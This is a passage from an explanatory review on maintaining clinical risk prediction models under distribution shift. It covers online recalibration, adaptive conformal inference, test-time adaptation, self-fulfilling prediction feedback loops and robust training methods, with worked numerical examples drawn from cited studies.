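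In simulations, the same algorithm adapted to covariate shift, label shift and concept shift without information about which was occurring. In one case, the inputs drifted until the original predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the algorithm reversed them with a negative slope. Its advantage was smaller on four real datasets with artificial drift, such as bank customers sorted roughly by age. On these datasets, periodically recalibrating on all the data so far did almost as well.

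Gupta and Ramdas also offer a guarantee about calibration itself. No deterministic method can have one, because an adversary who saw each prediction could make the event happen whenever the prediction was 50% or less, and prevent it otherwise. Their solution groups cases into bins of width ε by predicted risk and then picks the final prediction at random from nearby values. The expected calibration error is at most

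ε ÷ 2 + 2 ÷ (ε × √T)

With bins of 0.1 and 10,000 patients, this is 25 percentage points, which is useless for a 5% risk.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways updating can go wrong. Type I regret is how much worse the updated model does than the original, on average. Type II regret is how much worse it does than the best sequence of updates in hindsight. Frequent, large updates tend to increase Type I regret and reduce Type II regret. An analyst can set the prior to keep Type I regret below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the original model's loss, and the limit holds even if the Bayesian model of the data is wrong.

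They tested two versions on a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), using 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020. The diagnosis became rarer over time. On an index where 0 means perfect calibration, the unchanged model scored 1.53, a version that assumes one constant correction scored 0.69, and a version that lets the correction change scored 0.45. The last version needs a guess at how often and how much the correction will change. If the guess is wrong, the bounds still hold but can be much looser, because the Type I bound contains a term that grows with the assumed frequency of changes and doesn't shrink as more patients are observed.

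These guarantees apply to the average over all patients and the whole period. Feng and colleagues warn that an updated model can be worse than the original for a while, especially early on, or within a subgroup. To control Type I regret in each subgroup, a team would have to run a separate procedure for each.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, have a guarantee with much smaller numbers. Their method produces prediction sets, such as a range for a patient's length of stay that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction takes the width from past errors. If 90% of past predictions were within three days of the truth, the range is the prediction plus or minus three days. After a shift, that width may be wrong, so the adaptive method keeps changing the miss rate αₜ from which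 it calculates the width:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.001, which narrows it, so αₜ has no net change when one range in ten misses.

The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But αₜ is also a running count of misses, since it has moved from its starting level α₁ by γ times the difference between permitted and actual misses. That difference can't grow without limit, and after T patients

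|average miss rate − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] ÷ (γ × T)

With a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. After 10,000 patients it is 0.9 percentage points, so the miss rate must be between 9.1% and 10.9%, however the patient population changed. The bound doesn't require anyone to detect a shift, or the patients to be independent of one another.

The method also worked well in two applications. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 shares, and its miss rate over two-year periods stayed close to 10%. A fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, taking counties in order of time zone. The fixed method missed too often when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's miss rate stayed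 near its target.

However, the guarantee is weak for any single month. αₜ can end a month at most 1.02 away from where it started, so the month can have up to 102 more misses than it should. Among 500 patients, that would be 152 misses instead of 50, a miss rate of about 30%.

The guarantee is even weaker for a particular patient. If 9% of patients are women, the ranges could miss for every woman and for 1.1% of men, and the overall miss rate would still be 10%. A method that returned every possible value for nine patients and an empty range for the tenth would also meet the target, but it would give doctors no useful information.

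The step size γ works much like the forgetting factor. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès show that, in a simplified model, the best γ is larger when the distribution changes more between steps. They used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept αₜ fairly stable while still following the shifts. Their results for individual time steps also assume that the prediction model and the reference set of past errors stay fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls such assumptions clearly problematic, because a team would want to re-estimate both on recent data after a shift.

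### When outcomes arrive late

The 91/T bound requires each outcome to arrive before the next prediction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) extends the method to outcomes that arrive τ steps later. In effect, it splits the cases in rotation among τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, for example, the first sequence contains cases 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each sequence has its own αₜ and needs time to settle, so the bound becomes 91τ/T.

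For death within 30 days at the hospital with 500 patients a month, τ is about 500. After 10,000 patients the bound is 455 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Reducing it to 10 percentage points would take 455,000 patients, or 76 years. The bound is this loose largely because the patients are split into so many sequences. If the hospital kept a single αₜ and adjusted it as each outcome arrived, a similar argument would give a bound of about 9 percentage points after 10,000 patients, which would still allow a miss rate of 19% when the target is 10%.

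How much splitting weakens a guarantee depends on the method. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) applies splitting to a method that chooses which outcomes to look up. That method's bound on total regret grows only with the cube root of the delay, so a delay of 500 cases multiplies the bound by about 8.

Late outcomes may also describe a situation that has already passed. El Halabi and Brandt measure this by dividing the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If the correlation between errors decays exponentially with a memory of 20 steps, only e⁻², or about 14%, of it remains after a delay of 40 steps. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but it was a poorer guide to overall performance when only the size of the errors was correlated or when the process switched between regimes. A hospital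 can calculate the ratio only if it knows how quickly its model's past errors lose relevance.

### Adaptation without outcomes

Test-time adaptation avoids the wait for labels by adjusting a model using only new inputs. One method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions on new cases more confident. This can help when noise has made familiar images harder to recognise. But unlabelled data can't reveal a change in risk, so the method has to assume how the new inputs relate to risk. In the marker example, a new treatment has cut the carriers' risk from 80% to 50%. Making the model more confident would push their predicted risk above 80%, further from the true value.

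Adaptation can also fail without any visible sign. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) ran TENT with a high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs, and the model soon assigned every image to the same class. They built an alarm for such failures that needs no new labels. It extends the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using the model's uncertainty in place of its errors. In their experiments, the alarm detected this collapse and responded to severe noise within 25 steps, but did not go off on familiar images.

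The limit on false alarms then depends on an assumption about the substitute. The share of cases where the model is uncertain but right can rise above its original level by no more than the share where it is confident but wrong. This held in most of the experiments, but it failed throughout for an unadapted model under severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels.

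Changing only the order in which cases arrive can make a helpful adaptation harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, trained an image classifier on photographs and applied it to photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their adaptation recalculated the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, and combined the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the images arrived grouped by class, the adapted model's accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted model. The adaptation compares images within a batch, so it relies on the implicit assumption that each batch contains a reasonable mix of classes.

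The proposed remedy, PORTAL, uses a few labels from each batch to decide whether to adapt. It raised accuracy on the grouped images to 51.3%, slightly above the unadapted model's accuracy. In another experiment, always applying a harmful change lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while applying it only when three well-chosen labels per batch supported it raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Choosing batch by batch brought no benefit when adaptation reliably helped. On one such set of corrupted images, it gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for always adapting.

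PORTAL still assumes that the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled cases on which the candidate models make the same predictions. If they don't, more labels can make a wrong choice more certain. PORTAL also reuses old labels, which is safe only while the relation between predictions and true classes stays stable, so it periodically checks whether those labels are out of date. With a label delay of 30 days, a hospital would have to choose an adaptation using labels from patients seen at least 30 days earlier.

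## What happens when a model changes the outcomes it is judged by?

All the methods so far, including those that update after every patient, evaluate a model by the outcomes that follow its predictions. This test is fair only if the predictions don't affect the outcomes. That is true of weather forecasts, but hospitals adopt prediction models so that doctors will act on them, which can change the outcomes.

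Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of death without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk, so 100 patients die instead of 200. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, just as it would be if the model had overestimated risk by a factor of two. If the team responds by lowering the model's intercept so that the predicted risk drops to 10%, doctors stop treating, and 200 of the next 1,000 patients die. Now the model seems to underestimate risk, so the team raises the predictions back to 20%.

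| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Deaths per 1,000 | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 100 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 200 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 100 | 0.5 |

More data wouldn't help, because no prediction can match the death rate that results from it. Any prediction above 15% leads to treatment and a death rate of 10%, and any lower prediction leads to no treatment and a death rate of 20%. A model left at 20% would prevent 100 deaths a year, even though its predictions would always look too high.

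Continuous updating would hide the problem. The predicted risk would hover around 15%, because deaths become rarer whenever the prediction rises above the threshold and more common whenever it falls below. About half the patients would get the treatment, and about 150 in 1,000 would die. The predictions would match the overall death rate almost perfectly, but 50 more patients in every 1,000 would die than if nobody had updated the model.

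### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and the resulting treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade. They conclude that refitting may not always be the best response. Davis and colleagues add that updating on data affected by a model's use can remove the signals that made the model useful. The possible decline in LACE+'s observed-to-expected ratio is hard to interpret partly for this reason.

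Preventing deaths can also lower a model's AUROC. Suppose the example also includes 1,000 untreated patients with a 10% risk. Before doctors used the model, its AUROC was 0.60. Once treatment has lowered the first group's risk to 10%, both groups die at the same rate and the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

In a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai and colleagues found that retraining made a mortality model worse. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%. The study also covered hospitals that introduce one model after another or use several at once. An accurate model can still spoil the data for another model if both cover the same patients.

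### False alarms that become deaths

Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care. If the model predicts death for a patient who would have survived with treatment, and the doctor believes it, the patient gets palliative care instead and dies. The records then show a correct prediction. They do show the opposite mistake as an error, because a patient whom the model wrongly expects to survive gets treatment and dies anyway.

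The simulation used records of 31,269 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess, with a mortality of about 10%. Adam and colleagues set the model to initially flag 20% of the patients who would survive. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model would flag 180 of the other 900. If doctors always believed the model, the records would show 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model. The records would contain no false alarms, because every flagged patient would have died.

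When this feedback was absent, a random forest updated every year ranked patients better than one that was never updated, but it did worse when the feedback was present. In another test, a logistic regression's AUROC stayed stable over repeated updates while its false-positive rate on unaffected test patients kept rising. The updates moved more and more patients above the threshold but left their order roughly the same.

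Refitting on all the data so far slowed this rise, while refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst options. In the example, 180 of the past year's 280 recorded deaths (64%) are due to the model. If the team adds ten earlier years without feedback, the share falls to 14%. Guo and colleagues contrast this with Nestor and colleagues' finding that refitting on the previous year's data protected discrimination after a change of record system. A team deciding how much old data to use needs some idea of whether it faces an external shift, which is a reason to discard old data, or feedback, which is a reason to keep it.

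Adam and colleagues suggest watching for an increase in the true-positive rate, the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged. If the model flags 70 of the 100 patients who would die in any case, this rate rises from 70% to 89% when the 180 other deaths, all among flagged patients, enter the records. A real change in the patients could also raise the rate. Of the three remedies they tested, leaving every flagged patient out of the update set worked best. But leaving them out improved the AUROC on their data even without feedback, so the result is weak evidence that the remedy would work elsewhere.

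The paper calls the simulation a worst case because real doctors don't believe every prediction, and many patients whom a model wrongly expects to die would survive a mistaken decision. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time.

### Harm that improves the AUROC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that feedback can do harm even if nobody updates the model. In their example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy that won't help them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the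 patients who benefit most.

Suppose the centre used to give everyone radiotherapy, which raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 | 100 |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart. A team that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

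The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

This works because only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes got better or worse. It requires a model with a single yes-or-no input, an unchanged mix of patients and no other change in care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper evaluation.

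Calibration does reveal the change in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because the same prediction matches the risk under both policies, so the two risks must be equal. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude that it can't. If it helped doctors stop a burdensome and ineffective treatment, survival would stay the same but patients would be spared the side effects, which was the purpose of the radiotherapy policy.

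Recalibration can remove the remaining warning sign. If the centre lowers the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 20%, the model becomes perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is still 0.71, but patients keep dying for lack of radiotherapy. Unlike the predictions in the first example, these have stabilised at values that match the observed outcomes.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. The patient dies without it, as do others like them, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out whether it could now save these patients. The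 hospital misses this evidence even when ECMO would not have saved the patient. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that a prediction can block learning even if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about.

### Predicting the risk without treatment

Lenert and colleagues propose modelling treatments together with outcomes. In the first example, a model that accounted for the treatment halving the risk would predict a 20% risk without treatment and 10% with it. The expected number of deaths among 1,000 treated patients would then be 100, and the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.

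Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that recording treatments and adding them as inputs is not enough. Suppose half the patients are frail and have a 30% risk of death, the others have a 10% risk, and the records don't include frailty. Doctors treat only the frail patients and halve their risk to 15%. The treated patients still die more often than the untreated ones, so the treatment would look harmful in an ordinary regression. The regression would also estimate everyone's risk without treatment at 10%, below the threshold for treating anyone.

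A team must therefore either take the treatment's effect from a randomised trial or estimate it from its own records. The trial result is only usable if the effect is the same in the team's own patients. The records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. They must also include comparable untreated patients, and there are none if doctors treat everyone above the threshold. The team also has to account for treatments that start between the prediction and the outcome.

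A model that makes repeated predictions for the same person can also count a treatment's benefit twice, a problem that *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses. For example, British general practices should assess people's cardiovascular risk every five years. Suppose someone has a ten-year risk of 10% and a systolic blood pressure of 140, and a drug would reduce the risk by 20%, entirely by lowering the pressure to 130. The model correctly predicts a risk of 8% with the drug. At the next visit, it lowers its estimate by 20% because the person takes the drug and by about another 20% because their blood pressure is lower. It therefore predicts about 6.4%, although nothing has changed beyond what it had already predicted.

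The simplest solution is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment. This becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors, so Sperrin and colleagues also propose a model with two components. On the log-odds scale (or the equivalent for survival data), a follow-up prediction is

baseline prediction + β × (current risk factors − risk factors at the first visit)

The baseline prediction uses the modifiable risk factors from the first visit and the person's current age. It comes from an ordinary prediction model, which the team can fit to the data as well as possible. The β's are causal effects, such as the effect of lowering blood pressure on heart attacks, and the team fixes them in advance.

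Sperrin and colleagues applied their models to data on 4 million people in Britain. An earlier version, which fixed the risk factors' effects throughout the model, had an average calibration error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the two-component model. These errors measure how far predictions were from outcomes under the treatments people actually received, so they don't directly test the predictions for other treatments.

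The method requires a correct causal diagram linking treatments, risk factors and outcomes. It also assumes that treatments with the same effect on a risk factor have the same effect on the outcome through that factor. For example, a drug and a diet that both lower blood pressure by 10 points would have to prevent the same number of heart attacks through that reduction. Carrying forward the old blood pressure ignores any change that would have occurred without treatment.

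### Withholding predictions at random

Hospitals can avoid many of these assumptions by running a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which wards, teams or hospitals see the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe, because the difference in average outcomes between the groups measures the model's effect on patients. The model hasn't influenced outcomes in the group without predictions, so researchers can also use them to monitor and update it.

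This group can be small if the possible error is large. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 110 patients are enough to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk. Randomising whole wards requires more, since patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If the treatment halves deaths, withholding it from 110 patients leads to about 11 more deaths, which is hard to justify once doctors know it works. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

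The comparison also depends on what the doctors without predictions do. They will treat some patients on their own judgement, so their patients' outcomes reflect the risk under usual care, which is lower than the risk without treatment. Those who have worked with the model before may have learned to recognise the patients it would flag, in which case the model still influences their decisions.

Hospitals without a trial can look for patients whose care the model didn't influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions affected, and using cases where doctors had no prediction or treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. But doctors who treat despite such a prediction probably choose patients who look stronger than their records suggest, so these patients may do better than others with the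 same prediction.

### Monitoring that allows for treatment

A monitor can correct for treatment by weighting. Suppose doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients in the first example and leave 200 untreated, of whom 40 die. Each untreated patient had a 20% chance of going untreated and so stands for five patients:

estimated deaths without treatment = 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200

This matches the model's prediction, although only 120 of the 1,000 patients died. With detailed records, the analyst can estimate a separate chance for each kind of patient. The correction fails if doctors left patients untreated for reasons missing from the records. If the 200 were healthier than they appeared and only 20 died, the estimate would be 100, and the model would wrongly seem to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

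Such a monitor needs a record of who saw each prediction and what they did about it. According to I.M. Matters (2023), an American College of Physicians publication, Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking this because most of the proposed remedies rely on it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them, a fall in apparent accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

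Even complete records of who received treatment leave open how much it helped. Suppose doctors treat all 1,000 patients and 100 die. What this means for the model depends on the treatment's effect:

| Effect of treatment on risk | Risk without treatment | Is the original 20% still right? | Treat above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Reduces it by a quarter | 13% | No, too high | No |
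| None | 10% | No, too high | No |

The recorded outcomes are the same in every row. Guo and colleagues presented a choice between detecting degradation and making assumptions about its cause. But here the hospital cannot tell whether the model has degraded without knowing or assuming what the treatment does.

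## Can robust training make maintenance unnecessary?

If a model kept predicting well no matter what changed, a hospital wouldn't need to detect shifts, diagnose their causes or estimate how treatment had affected outcomes. Guo and colleagues (2022) tested whether training could produce such a model with relatively few assumptions about the shift.

The hope that robust training can make maintenance unnecessary rests on some patterns lasting longer than others. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs will still have this effect next year. Patients who receive them also die more often, because doctors give them to severely ill patients, but this association can change whenever prescribing habits do. A model that relies on the drugs' effect on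 blood pressure should therefore stay accurate for longer than one that relies on their association with death.

### What each method assumes

Developers look for lasting patterns by comparing environments, which are parts of the training data from different years or hospitals. In domain generalization, they have outcomes from several environments and want a model that works in a new one. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they also have inputs from the new environment, but no outcomes. Ordinary training ignores environments and minimizes the average error over all cases.

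Group distributionally robust optimization minimises the error in the worst environment instead:

choose the model with the smallest value of max over environments e of (average error in e)

A model's error on any mixture of the training years is at most its error on the worst of those years. The method therefore limits the error on future patients if they resemble such a mixture, but not if they differ from everything in the training data.

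A neural network first converts a patient's inputs into a set of numbers, the representation Z, and then makes its prediction from Z. Invariant risk minimization searches for a representation for which the same final step is the best predictor in every environment. It assumes that P(Y|Z), the risk for a given value of Z, will also stay the same in the future.

Distribution matching aims to make a model's representations or predictions similar across environments. Guo and colleagues tested three versions. Correlation alignment matches the means and covariances of the representations, and maximum mean discrepancy reduces differences between the distributions of predictions. Adversarial learning trains a second network to predict the environment and adjusts the original model to make that prediction harder. None of these methods requires outcomes to match the distributions, so developers can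 also use them for unsupervised domain adaptation.

Matching the representations is not enough to keep predictions right, because the risk for a given representation must stay the same too. But if both stay the same, so does the overall outcome rate:

P(Y) = sum over z of P(Y|z) × P(z)

Perfect matching therefore can't give correct risks in both periods if the outcome has become more or less common. It can also ruin a sound model. In the marker example, half the old patients and 68% of the new ones carry the marker. Any representation that distinguishes carriers from non-carriers has a different distribution in the two periods, so exact matching forces the model to give everyone the same risk. Under covariate shift, the original model would have been perfectly calibrated on the new patients, with an AUROC of 0.77, but matching would reduce its AUROC to 0.5.

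In practice, developers add the difference between environments to the training error as a penalty and choose the penalty's weight. A small weight does little harm but barely makes the model more robust.

### The test on intensive care patients

Guo and colleagues used records of patients admitted to intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. To protect privacy, the database gives only the three-year period in which each patient was admitted, so the data fell into four periods of 9,000 to 10,300 patients. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted four outcomes: death in hospital within a week, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis within a week and invasive ventilation within a day.

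Without updates, the performance loss varied between tasks. It was largest for sepsis, where the AUROC of networks trained on data from 2008–2010 was 0.090 lower by 2017–2019.

Guo and colleagues then trained the robust methods on data from 2008–2016 and compared them with ordinary training on the same years. The adaptation methods also received inputs from 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, and the number of patients made no meaningful difference. On the 2017–2019 data, the AUROC differences between robust and ordinary training ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. Guo and colleagues concluded that the methods had not made the models more robust.

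The abstract doesn't specify which result was subtracted from which to get this range. If positive values meant that robust training was better, its largest gain would equal the largest gain from adding six years of newer data to ordinary training (0.049). That would hardly be a failure, so positive values probably mean robust training did worse.

Guo and colleagues illustrated the shift's effect on patients with an example of 100 people admitted to intensive care, 11 of whom develop sepsis. In the example, doctors act if the predicted risk is above 10%.

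| Training data | Tested on | False alarms (of 89) | Missed cases (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial learning and 1,500 unlabelled new patients | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Newer training data helped more than adversarial learning did. Adding training data from 2011–2016 prevented three false alarms and two missed cases. Adversarial learning prevented one more false alarm, though that difference is mostly due to rounding.

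Networks trained on current patients usually had a higher AUROC on those patients than networks trained on 2008–2016 data, by up to 0.071. For sepsis at the 10% threshold, though, the current model raised six fewer false alarms but missed one more case. A model trained on current patients is also an unrealistic standard, because a hospital doesn't have those patients' outcomes when it needs the predictions.

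Several things may explain the failure. Distribution matching needs stable outcome rates, but the share of patients with long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2% and the share with sepsis fell from 12.7% to 10.6%. Three training periods from one hospital also offer little variety for learning which patterns last. The selection procedure tended to choose penalties too weak to have much effect, although stronger ones didn't help either. It evaluated penalties on patients from 2014–2016, a period that was also in the training data, so it did little to reward robustness.

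### Small gains between hospitals

Londschien and colleagues had more varied data, with 400,000 patients in nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, adds a penalty to the usual squared error. For each training hospital or database it minimises

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × number of cases × (average error)²

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes a model more for predicting too high in one hospital and too low in another. In the linear version, γ also represents how much larger the future shift may be than the differences between the training hospitals.

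In predictions of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, a day ahead, the penalty typically reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 3% in the databases where it helped. The gains tended to be largest for the databases least like the training data. These percentages are small, but a hospital would sometimes have needed twice as many local patients to train a model of its own that matched the improved one.

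It is hard to choose γ before seeing data from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out each training database in turn and picked the value that worked best on the left-out data. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual databases, such as one from a Chinese children's hospital. A developer who wants the full benefit must therefore guess how different the new hospital will be.

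For most of the databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had outcomes for 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. A hospital with 500 patients a month would reach 10,000 in 20 months. For some predictions at the children's hospital, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

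Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, also report an average AUROC gain of about 0.02 from a method that combines artificial training cases with a search for invariant patterns. They used data from 1999 to 2008, training on diabetes patients from one racial group and testing on the others. Because they split the data by race rather than by time, their result is not evidence that such a model would stay accurate through ten years of medical change.

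### Preparing for a plausible future

The best result over time comes from Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*. Their method, ADAPT, predicts suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted averages of their coefficients, and keep those that still predict reasonably well for a held-out sample of current patients.
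3. Choose the model whose worst performance is best if any of these averages turns out to describe the future.

The second step is meant to avoid the excessive caution of maximin, a method that prepares a model for the worst mixture of all past years, including years that no longer resemble the present. The table compares the methods by their AUROC in the training year and by their loss after eight years, expressed as a percentage of the amount by which a newly trained model's AUROC exceeds 0.5.

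| Method | AUROC in the training year | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.65% |
| One model for all years so far | 0.800 | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | More than 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 5.16% |

If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80, a loss of 7.65% lowers it to about 0.78 and a loss of 12.1% to about 0.76. Maximin's AUROC fell least, but only because it started lower. In 2020, ADAPT models trained in earlier years had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.846 for models trained on all years up to the same date. ADAPT also did best when Xiong and colleagues applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals.

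This improves on the 2022 results, but it concerns only the ranking of patients, because Xiong and colleagues report no calibration results. They trained on 20 patients without a suicide attempt for every patient with one, which gives an artificial outcome rate of 1 in 21. A hospital would have to correct the intercept before using the predicted risks. ADAPT also needs recent outcomes for its second step, and it assumes the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues accept that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other strategies.

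Outside medicine, similar ideas have done worse. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to build future models from past ones for six kinds of task, including summarising news and classifying satellite images. Some of their methods averaged the parameters of past models. Another extended the recent trend:

future parameters = latest parameters + α × (latest − previous parameters) ÷ time between them

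No method consistently beat using the latest model. The best α was sometimes negative, so following the trend would have moved the parameters in the wrong direction. Only shrinking the latest model's parameters towards zero consistently avoided making predictions worse.

ADAPT's averages may have worked better partly because it used regressions. A coefficient for alcoholism has the same role in every year's model, so averaging it makes sense. Two neural networks can make identical predictions with completely different parameters, and a model built from the average of those parameters may not make useful predictions. ADAPT also checks its averages against current outcomes, whereas Madaan and colleagues allowed no access to future data. They conclude that without such access or strong assumptions about how the data change, future data can be arbitrarily different from past data.

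### Pretraining on millions of records

Another approach is to learn from many more patients, without explicitly looking for invariant patterns. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained neural networks on health records from Stanford. These foundation models learn by predicting which medical codes will appear on the next day that a patient's record has an entry. This training needs no outcome labels, so the models can learn from every patient with enough history, not just those relevant to one prediction.

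They then froze the network and used it to summarise each patient's history in 800 numbers. A logistic regression on these numbers predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, readmission within 30 days or transfer to intensive care. For comparison, they fitted ordinary logistic regressions to indicators of which codes appeared in the record and when. They trained both kinds of model on data from 2009–2012 and tested them on patients from as late as 2021.

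After five to nine years, the AUROC had fallen by an average of 3% with pretraining and 7% without it on tasks where discrimination clearly deteriorated. For transfers to intensive care, the loss in 2017–2021 was 3.3% with pretraining and 8.0% without it. For readmission, the loss was larger with pretraining (7.3%) than without it (4.4%). The pretrained models also ranked patients better in absolute terms on every task except readmission.

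Pretraining had mixed effects on calibration, however, and sometimes made it worse. In 2017–2021, the pretrained models were less well calibrated for long stays and deaths than networks of the same design trained directly on each task. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* likewise concludes that periodic recalibration remains necessary.

In a further experiment, transformer networks ranked patients from 2020–2021 increasingly well as the pretraining data grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. The larger scale may have made them more robust, but the larger datasets were also more recent. The smallest ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the improvement.

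*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the recency of pretraining text alone affects how well language models perform. Models pretrained on text from one year did worse on text from other years as the gap widened, especially when the test text was newer. If health records behave similarly, a hospital would have to keep repeating the pretraining to retain its benefit, which is a form of maintenance.

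There is still little evidence from practice. Guo et al. reviewed 53 studies of foundation models for health records. Only 26% tested a model on external data, and none described using one in patient care.

Pretraining also depends on consistent codes. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports good predictions of chronic disease in American and Taiwanese records, and stresses the importance of aligning the codes of different health systems. Someone has to know which codes mean the same thing before the network can benefit from that alignment.

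### When the cause is known

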